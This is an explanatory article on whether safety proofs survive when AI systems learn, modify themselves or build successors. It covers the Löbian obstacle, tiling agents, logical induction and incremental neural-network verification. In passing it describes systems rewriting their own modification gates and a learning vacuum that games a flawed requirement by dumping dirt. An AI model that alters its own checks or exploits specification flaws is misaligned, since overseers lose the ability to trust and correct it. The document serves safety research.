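# Verifying safety properties of self-modifying and continually learning AI systems

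## What the problem is and why change undermines a proof

Formal verification means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system satisfies a stated formal property. Engineers use proofs where failures would be serious, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. For example, the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel proved that it matches a formal specification. But a proof applies to one particular system, and many AI systems change after they have been checked. In continual learning, new data changes a system's learned parameters after deployment. In self-modification, a system changes its own code, parameters, tools or decision procedure. The system that results from such a change, or a new system that the old one builds, is called its successor. The problem is to work out how far a proof about the old system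 still applies to its successor.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) put this problem on the field's research agenda. Their article drew on a conference held that year and became the basis of an open letter with several thousand signatures. They discuss verification as both a short-term priority, where the difficulty comes from learning, and a long-term one, where it comes from systems that rewrite themselves.

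### What a verification theorem covers

Russell and colleagues write that a verification theorem has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." The specification consists of ψ, the property to prove, and φ, the conditions under which it should hold.

A controller runs the pump that fills a water tank, which holds 100 litres. Once a second it reads the level x. If x ≤ 98, it runs the pump for that second, and otherwise it leaves the pump off. The assumptions φ are that the tank starts at or below 100 litres, the sensor is exact, the pump adds at most 2 litres a second, and no other water comes in. The requirement ψ is that the level never exceeds 100. If the level is at most 98, the pump adds at most 2 litres, so the level stays within 100. If the level is above 98 but at most 100, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. In both cases the level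 is still at most 100 a second later, so by induction ψ always holds.

That is a complete proof, and the numbers 98 and 2 are part of it. The theorem concerns this controller attached to this pump.

It also doesn't show that the controller is worth having. A controller that never runs the pump satisfies ψ but leaves the tank empty. Russell and colleagues separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), which concerns whether a system that meets its specification also behaves as people want. They borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

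A verified system can therefore go wrong if φ is false in the real world, or if its behaviour satisfies ψ but is still highly undesirable. Proof cannot rule out the second case, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

Change makes the gap worse because preserving ψ through every update also preserves the mistakes in ψ, which the system may later learn to exploit. A vacuum cleaner too simple to discover the dumping trick would work well under the faulty requirement for years. A cleaner that keeps learning may one day find the trick without ever violating its specification.

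### How change breaks the argument

In the simplest case, the system changes so that the proof no longer describes it. Suppose the tank controller learns from complaints about low water and raises its threshold to 99. At 99 litres the pump adds 2 and the tank overflows. The theorem about the old controller is still true, but that controller is no longer in use. A change to 97 would have been safe, but the original proof doesn't establish that either. Someone has to either redo the proof after the change or prove in advance that every threshold at or below 98 is safe. The more general theorem still applies after any amount of learning that keeps the threshold in that range. Such a proof is easy for a controller with one adjustable number, but a neural network has millions or billions of them, and no comparably simple description of which values are safe.

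How much of a proof survives an update depends partly on how the proof is structured. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, splits a system into parts with a contract for each, so that engineers need to re-test or re-verify only the parts that changed. This matters most for the learned parts, which change most often. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that keeps to a component's interface contract may need only local re-checking, but a change in the boundary between components may invalidate several claims further along in the argument. For example, replacing the tank's sensor with another exact one leaves the rest of the argument intact, but if the new sensor can be wrong by a litre, the argument fails even though the controller hasn't changed.

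Even an update that improves a system can undermine a proof about it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defended AI system that its developers repair each time they find a successful attack. Its results require the condition D<sub>t</sub> ⊆ D<sub>t+1</sub>, which means roughly that whatever the defence covers after one round, it still covers after the next. Testing each update only against the newest attack does not establish this, because the latest fix can undo an earlier one. Every update therefore has to meet the new requirement and all the old ones, so the list of checks grows with each update.

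Change can also make φ false without altering the verified artifact. Suppose the tank controller keeps its threshold of 98, but a separate scheduling program learns that a higher pump pressure saves time. The pump now delivers 3 litres a second, so the level can reach 98 + 3 = 101. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer describe the tank. Learning systems are especially prone to this problem because their own actions partly determine the conditions they meet. A delivery robot verified for dry floors may learn a short cut across a wet loading dock, and inspecting its braking code would not reveal the problem. The assumptions themselves need to be checked during operation, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this as one of the jobs of runtime monitoring.

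The hardest case is when the part that changes is the checker. Suppose the engineers let the controller adjust its threshold, but only through a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification before it takes effect. This gate accepts a new threshold θ only if θ + 2 ≤ 100. The safety proof now depends on the gate, so the learner can propose any threshold. But if the system can also rewrite the gate, perhaps to make it faster or to handle a second pump, a faulty new gate may accept a threshold of 99, and every later modification will depend on that gate. The new gate must therefore be checked too. If the system does this itself, the assurance comes from its own reasoning about reasoning much like its own.

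*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), Richard Mallah's survey of open problems for the Future of Life Institute, states that if a system reaches superintelligence by improving itself, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about its modifications, and on its successors' ability to reason equally well. "Entirely" is too strong unless the system controls every check on itself. Engineers can avoid this dependence by requiring each modification to pass a check that the system cannot alter. However, that check does not improve when the system does, so it may eventually reject safe modifications because it cannot analyse them.

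### The claims of the 2015 agenda

Russell and colleagues did not say that verifying such systems is impossible, and their actual claims are worth setting out closely.

In the short-term part, they begin by contrasting AI systems with ordinary software. Programmers define the correctness of ordinary software relative to a fixed and known machine model, while an AI system, especially a robot, operates in an environment its designers only partly know. One response is to verify only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Another is to let the system learn what its designers did not know, but they write that this makes verification more difficult.

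The guarantees that statistics offers for learning are of the "probably approximately correct" kind, with two small numbers, ε and δ. In the simplest textbook case a learner picks one rule from a finite set H, and the rule makes no mistakes on m samples, all drawn independently from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on further samples from that distribution is at most ε, provided that

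m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a network of a million weights with 8 bits each, ln |H| is about 5.5 million. An error rate of one in a thousand then requires about 5.5 billion samples, and a controller that acts once a second with that error rate would still err about 86 times a day. Sharper bounds exist for particular models, but the example shows why Russell and colleagues call the necessary sample sizes prohibitively large. They also object that most such bounds assume either supervised learning from independent samples or a single agent with a simple architecture and a full view of its surroundings, settings they call "somewhat unrealistic". A deployed learner that changes its surroundings also changes the distribution its samples come from, so the bound fails for the same reason the tank proof did when the pump got stronger.

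They add that one must still solve the standard problem of proving that the software correctly implements the intended learning algorithm. Such a proof would not show what the algorithm will go on to learn. They see some promise in partial programs, in which the designer fixes structural constraints on behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. They conclude that much remained to be done before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent will learn to meet its design criteria in realistic settings.

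The long-term part discusses systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". Here Russell and colleagues describe a different kind of difficulty, which comes from logic and which more data would not solve. They write that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove "in the obvious way" that another system that works much like it is accurate, because any system able to prove this would be inconsistent. This limit comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

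The "obvious way" is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and then to trust all of its conclusions. Approving a tank controller with a threshold of 97 does not require this, since the old system can check the sum 97 + 2 directly. The difficulty, now usually called the Löbian obstacle, arises when the successor will act on proofs that its predecessor has not seen. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet clear whether or how this problem can be overcome", and they left open whether other verification methods of similar strength would face a similar one. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute survey described the same difficulty and reported progress in getting around it. The survey also called the more ordinary half of the problem, future changes to a learner as new data arrives, an underexplored challenge.

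### Kinds of change in present systems

Today's AI systems change after their release by several routes, and a proof or an evaluation fares differently under each.

The most direct way to change a neural network is to update its weights, the learned numbers inside it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of doing this in deployment is losing certification, more than the computing time it takes. The usual methods of teaching a released language model something new all produce a different file, but the benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs refer to the old one. *In-Cell Learning* relies on the fact that many released models store each weight as a coarse 4-bit code. It confines the learned change to the interval that rounds back to the same code, and proves that training cannot leave that interval. In a run of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter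 model, all 6.9 billion constrained weights rounded back to their stored codes each time.

This theorem applies to a system that keeps learning, and it has the same form as the general theorem about thresholds at or below 98. It guarantees that operators can withdraw the update and recover the original file exactly, but Liu and colleagues state that the updated model is a different function and that they do not claim the old validation carries over to it. Their measurements also show a change in performance. Over a full cycle of updates, the model lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

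Some systems update themselves continually while in use, which leaves no natural moment to check them. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) compares existing methods and lists such test-time updates as having no guarantee for any individual call, whereas offline methods can bound the difference between two fixed networks.

Other changes leave the weights untouched. A language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its stored memory and the tools it can call. Its operators, or the agent itself, can edit all of these, so a result about the weights alone covers only part of what determines its behaviour. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software engineering with AI agents, proposes that such systems keep "lessons", rules that link a class of failures to a fix, and that engineers build each lesson into a requirement, an evaluator, a monitor, a guard in the code or a deployment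 policy. Several of these are themselves checks, so this kind of learning routinely changes the checker. Such lessons could develop the same problems as the hand-written rules of earlier expert systems, which grew inconsistent and hard to maintain. Agents can produce candidate lessons faster than people can validate them, and lessons with outdated assumptions need to be revised or retired.

An agent may also rewrite the ordinary code that calls the model, passes it tools and decides when to stop, as self-improving coding agents do. Researchers have more experience proving properties of such code than of model weights, but much of what the code does still depends on the model's answers.

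Lastly, AI systems help build the models that replace them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

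A newly trained model may share no weights with its predecessor and may even have a different architecture, so a theorem about the old weights would not apply to it. Developers can still reuse the specification and the procedure for checking a model against it, provided both still fit what the new model can do.

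## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A system that builds its own successor could try to prove that the successor meets the specification before handing over control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the simplest agent of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. A set of an agent's properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in itself or its successors, so that they repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most direct design doesn't tile, for a logical reason that a faster computer would not overcome.

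Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, he argued that a self-modifying system should not run an independent risk of catastrophe with each change. If every change carries a one-in-a-million risk, a million changes carry a risk of 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. Testing leaves some risk with each change. A proof can fail only if its axioms are false or somebody checked it wrongly, and if the axioms are true, the millionth theorem is as reliable as the first.

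### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough for arithmetic. The agent takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of the sentence Safe(a). For the tank controller, Safe(a) means that the level stays within 100 litres if the controller does a. Anyone who accepts T's axioms can conclude that this agent is safe, because they accept that whatever T proves is true, and the agent takes only actions that T proves safe.

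Now the agent considers building a successor that searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule. Building it is also an action, so the agent first needs a proof in T that building it is safe. Write □φ for "T proves φ". By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that

the successor does a → □Safe(a).

But it needs to prove that

the successor does a → Safe(a).

To conclude that an action is safe because T proves it safe, the system needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a the successor might take, where □ means "T proves that".

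T proves that running the pump when the tank is full is unsafe. The successor could still do it if T also proved it safe. To rule this out, the agent must prove that T does not prove both, which means proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955: if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The derivation uses three facts about provability in T.

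- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check a finished proof.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because chaining two proofs gives a third.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also uses a self-referring sentence. For any φ, Gödel's methods give a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Roughly, L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

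1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L asserts.
8. □L, from line 7 by the first fact.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

So T can prove "if T proves a safe, then a is safe" only for actions that T proves safe anyway. If T proved it for all actions, T would prove every action safe, including the one that overflows the tank, and would be inconsistent. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from approving its successor in this way, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

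### Trusting a weaker theory

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is reliable, so one possible repair is for each successor to reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the base theory, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the axioms "if T<sub>0</sub> proves φ, then φ", let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus the same axioms about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that reasons in T<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>2</sub>, which can approve one that reasons in T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that reasons in T<sub>0</sub>. The chain stops there because T<sub>0</sub> contains no axiom about the reliability of any theory as strong as itself.

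Starting with a higher theory delays the end of the chain of successors but doesn't prevent it. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite numbers, to a theory T<sub>ω</sub> that includes every T<sub>n</sub>. But an agent using T<sub>ω</sub> must give its successor some particular T<sub>n</sub>, and from there only n more steps remain. The same happens from any infinite starting point, because the ordinal numbers that index the theories can't decrease forever.

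Each step down to a weaker theory also reduces the successor's reasoning ability. Goodstein sequences, for example, are sequences of whole numbers that usually grow enormously before they fall to zero. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. The next theory up can prove the general statement. A successor that uses a weaker theory can therefore prove less mathematics than the agent that built it, although self-improvement is supposed to make successors more capable.

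### What the obstacle does not block

The obstacle applies to trusting everything proved by a reasoner at least as strong as oneself. An agent can still prove that a particular change, such as the tank controller's new threshold of 97, is safe, because that proof doesn't involve any claim about what T can prove.

Nor does it affect a fixed proof checker that the system cannot alter, since engineers can believe T's axioms without proving them reliable inside T. The engineers can even let the system replace the checker under a narrower rule, which requires a proof that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. T can prove this about two programs without proving that its own theorems are reliable. But under this rule the system can never adopt stronger axioms, and it obeys the rule only because the engineers imposed it.

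Practical systems search only for proofs up to some length. For any fixed limit k, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ" by checking every string up to that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with k. A bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out a general argument that avoids this search. Suppose T proves, for all large k, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, where f grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then T already proves φ(k) for all large k. The theorem also shows that two different programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each is written to cooperate when it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and the length limits are suitable. Earlier designs relied on the programs having identical code.

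An agent could also avoid the obstacle by working out everything its successor will do and proving each action safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled this out with what they called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting its every action, because a successor that predictable would hardly be smarter than its builder. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms. For instance, it may verify that the successor will move its motors only after producing a valid proof, without knowing which proofs the successor will find. Similarly, a person can be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves.

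### Partial escapes and their costs

The 2013 draft contains two constructions that get past the obstacle. One uses an endless chain of theories U<sub>0</sub>, U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub>, ..., each with an axiom that the next one is reliable. In its plain form the chain is inconsistent. U<sub>0</sub> can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in U<sub>1</sub>. Since U<sub>0</sub> has an axiom that U<sub>1</sub> is reliable, it can prove its own reliability, and by Löb's theorem any theory that can do this is inconsistent.

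Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition. U<sub>n</sub> accepts the theorems of U<sub>n+1</sub> only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard version of set theory. If ZF is consistent, a mechanical check confirms the condition for each n, so every generation can approve the next without losing strength. U<sub>0</sub> cannot prove the condition for all n at once, which blocks the shifting trick. However, U<sub>0</sub> does prove that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent, which few mathematicians would want a powerful system to use as a premise.

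The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a single unknown whole number κ to the theory. Its new axiom is that if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. The resulting theory is consistent, by induction on κ. The new axiom has no effect when κ = 0, and if the theory's axioms are true for κ = n, then so are its theorems, which makes the new axiom true for κ = n + 1. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its builder can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The designers know that κ can be as large as they like, but it is not clear what κ should mean to the agent. The guarantee also covers only κ steps, and a designer would want one with no time limit.

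Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015). HOL is a higher-order logic used for computer-checked proofs, and their program produces theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They avoid Löb's theorem by adding the assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists, which lets them build a model of HOL inside HOL. To handle systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

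The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had Fallenstein and Kumar's paper reviewed when it considered funding MIRI. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes an external reviewer who pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. The reviewer added that they seemed not to have built an executable checker for proofs embedded within HOL, which such a program would need. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed and wrote that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

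*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. The defining condition treats these probabilities as prices for bets, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its own future beliefs. Let I be 1 if the algorithm's probability for φ on some later day will be above p, and 0 if it will be below. Then today's expectations satisfy, approximately,

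E[φ · I] ≥ p · E[I],

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. In other words, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p, the algorithm already gives φ a probability of about p or more.

Löb's argument doesn't carry over because the trust is approximate. In the exact theorem, the function I rises smoothly from 0 to 1 near p, so there is no sharp jump for a self-referring sentence to exploit. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so extending it to an agent that has new code and chooses actions would require a further argument.

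### Whether the obstacle matters

Some critics with experience in program analysis have asked why the system should not attach a proof of safety to each modification, since it can choose modifications that are easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and overestimate which regions can lead to which others. This would leave a finite problem that a computer can always decide. The system would reject some safe changes because their proofs are too hard, but the critics consider this acceptable.

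Defenders of MIRI's work reply that the difficulty begins once each modification must come with a proof. The designers of the first system can't analyse its millionth descendant, which will use ideas they don't have. They rely on a general argument that each generation builds only safe successors because its own builder made sure it would. The first system can't foresee its millionth descendant any better than they can, so it needs the same argument, which assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. This reply is convincing for an open-ended chain of reasoners that each design the next. It is weak for a learning tank controller, or for a coding agent whose changes all go through a fixed checker. For those systems, attaching a proof to each modification, as the critics propose, is enough.

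The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle comes from mistakenly demanding that an agent prove its own logic sound. No reasoner can do this, yet people go on reasoning, because they believe that their logic fits the world and correct it when it fails. If an agent holds such a belief about a logic L without adding it to L as an axiom, it can accept any proof in L, whoever produced it.

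A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objected that this only creates a larger system, L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent using the larger system can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it still cannot trust itself. The essay's author accepted Löb's theorem but replied that the successor's other beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in L. That works for handing over a fixed job of proving theorems, but not when the successor must approve a successor of its own, because that requires the extra belief. Building the belief into its decision rule would bring back the fixed checker.

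Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One thought it probably would not arise for probabilistic reasoners that judge their reliability from the same kinds of evidence as people do. Soares agreed with most of this and wrote that advanced AI systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based", but he considered logic the best tool available for studying how a system with limited powers of deduction should reason about programs, including its own. When another adviser argued that real agents will use heuristics, Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that would fail, the heuristic will probably fail too. His reply is plausible, but it assumes that heuristic reasoners would be approximating the proof-based agent.

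The same adviser suggested adding enough reliability axioms to cover any given finite number of generations. Soares granted that this helps "in a sense" but said it misses the underlying problem, because MIRI was studying the obstacle to learn what current models of reasoning lack. But for an engineer who needs a thousand generations, starting from T<sub>1000</sub> is a workable solution, and the loss of strength with each generation may never be noticeable in practice.

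### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) leaves the logical setting. It cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that tiling might be much simpler there, though Armstrong had not proved a positive result. The paper's agents choose by expected utility, and an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it does not prefer to modify that other self. The results therefore concern an agent's preferences and do not establish that its behaviour meets a safety specification, since an agent with a harmful goal can also tile.

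Some work on this question uses updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai in 2009, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent would keep its $10 after seeing heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

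UDT 1.1, one of two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), picks a whole policy at once, which is a complete table of what to do after each possible observation. Its tiling theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. For example, the value can depend on whether the agent walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++. For any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without self-modification produces the same outward behaviour and therefore has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

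Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". A single computation settles every choice in advance, so the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another, and the Vingean principle does not apply. Real agents also cannot compute their whole policy at once.

UDT 1.0 picks one action at a time, while uncertain about what it will do elsewhere. This is more realistic, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, without remembering the first press. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to its other self pressing green, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below one third, it presses red, and would gain by rewriting itself into UDT 1.1. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: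 if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each action it recommends must look at least as good as the agent's own choice. With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues are unhappy with this theorem as well, because the agent's trust in itself depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

They then prove a third theorem, in which the agent does reason about its own decision procedure. It knows that its later action will maximise expected utility, but not which action that will be, as the Vingean principle requires. The theorem restricts each self-modification to changing the response to only one observation, without triggering further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot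 learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a point at which it has seen all the consequences.

They consider the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption too strong. It requires the agent to assign its unknown future choice at least the value of the best available option, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this estimate to fall short by ε and shows that the shortfall doesn't grow through the proof. The agent's preference for a self-modification can then be at most ε. For that preference to fall to zero, ε must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over all available modifications.

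## Re-checking a learned component after it changes

Attaching a proof to each modification is practical only if the proofs can be produced fast enough, and a system that learns continually may need a new one every few seconds. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes two approaches. One is to prove in advance that a certain kind of learning step always preserves the required property, so steps of that kind need no re-checking. The other is to quickly re-verify the property after each step.

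Gordon's agents follow plans written as finite-state automata, which list the possible states, the actions allowed in each, and the rules for moving between them, called transitions. In her running example, one rover on another planet collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. A model checker, a program that searches all the states the plans can reach, checks whether every allowed sequence of actions has the required property. The agents then adapt their plans during use by changing the transitions.

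Suppose the second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. A learning step that only rules out some sequences of actions cannot break this rule, because every sequence already obeyed it. A step that allows a new sequence might break it, so the agents must check again. For such steps, Gordon wrote algorithms that re-check only what the step could have affected. One of them ran up to half a billion times as fast as standard verification. The speedup can be this large because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, while a learning step changes only a small part of one agent's plan. Neural networks lack this advantage because a single training update usually changes nearly every weight slightly.

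### How a verifier handles a neural network

For a neural network, the assumptions φ in a verification theorem usually limit the inputs, and the requirement ψ limits the outputs. For example, every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph must receive the same label. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. In the most common design, it then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

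A verifier cannot try every input, so it calculates bounds. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x) and h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>. The requirement is y ≤ 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the requirement. This bound is too loose, because h<sub>1</sub> reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h<sub>2</sub> only when x = −1. To tighten it, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then h<sub>2</sub> = 0 and y ≤ 1. If x < 0, then h<sub>1</sub> = 0 and y ≤ 1. The requirement therefore holds for every input.

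Larger networks need many more splits, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have as many as 2<sup>300</sup> cases, although good verifiers settle most of them in large groups. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means that whatever they prove is true, but they may stop without an answer.

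### Reusing the old proof after an update

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes how reusing bounds from the original proof can shorten the next one. For each layer i, the verifier records a set S<sub>i</sub> that contains every value the layer can produce from the permitted inputs. After an update, it checks that the new first layer still sends all permitted inputs into S<sub>1</sub>, that each later layer still sends everything in S<sub>i</sub> into S<sub>i+1</sub>, and that the last layer's outputs are still safe. If all these checks succeed, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so they can run in parallel.

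This often works because the recorded sets are larger than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, rough bounds put a neuron's value between 0 and 12 when two inputs range from −1 to 1. If the inputs can go up to 1.1, the same rough method gives an upper bound of 12.4, which is outside the recorded set. But an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies. If a check fails at one layer, the verifier can enlarge the set there and check whether a later recorded set still contains the results, though in the worst case it has to start again.

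Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track using a camera. They fine-tuned its network four times. Re-checking took 4% to 38% of the original time after the weights changed, and 0.16% to 5% when only the range of inputs grew. However, they left out the convolutional layers, which process the image itself, and verified only the layers after them, largely because existing tools could not handle the whole network. The proof therefore did not cover how the network turns the camera image into the numbers that the later layers take as input.

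Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the case splits from the original network's proof. Their tool, IVAN, records which neurons the verifier split on and how much each split improved the bounds. For an updated network with the same architecture, it starts from the old list of cases, leaves out splits that helped little, and splits further only where the new bounds are too loose. In a small worked example, a proof from scratch needs nine bounding calculations. Reusing the old cases reduces this to five, and also removing an unhelpful split reduces it to three.

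Reusing splits is sound however much the weights have changed, because the cases still cover every input and IVAN recalculates the bounds for each one. A large change only makes the proof slower. Given enough time, IVAN either proves the property or finds a counterexample, whereas Cheng and Yan's conditions can fail for a safe network.

Ugare and colleagues tested networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons. On image classifiers, where the property was that small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best single case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up. But the updates in their main tests came from rounding the weights to save memory, and coarser rounding reduced the speed-up,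 on one classifier from 4.4 times with 16-bit weights to 2.0 times with 8-bit weights. A network that keeps learning can move much further from the version with the original proof, so the old splits may become less useful unless the verifier renews them along the way. The number of cases to check can also double with each additional neuron, so even a steady fourfold speed-up does little to make larger networks verifiable.

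Newer work reuses conclusions as well as splits. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores "conflicts", combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has shown to be impossible. When a later question about the same network concerns a smaller set of inputs, the verifier can skip those combinations, which made it up to 1.9 times as fast. The method does not carry over directly to a learning network, because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

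### Proving a range of weights in advance

Gordon's other strategy, giving a guarantee before the learning step, also has a version for neural networks. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) replaces each weight with an interval and calculates bounds that hold for any weights within those intervals. The proof still applies after learning as long as every weight stays inside its interval.

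Consider a network with the output w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output must not exceed 2. If the weights are positive, the largest output is w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>, when both inputs are 1. Suppose the engineers verify the whole range with w<sub>1</sub> in [0.6, 1.0] and w<sub>2</sub> in [0.7, 1.0]. The worst case is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2, so the property holds throughout. Three updates then have different results:

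| New weights (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) | Inside the verified range? | Largest output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.85) | Yes | 1.80 | The old proof covers it |
| (1.1, 0.7) | No | 1.80 | Safe, but needs a new check |
| (1.2, 0.9) | No | 2.10 | Violates the property |

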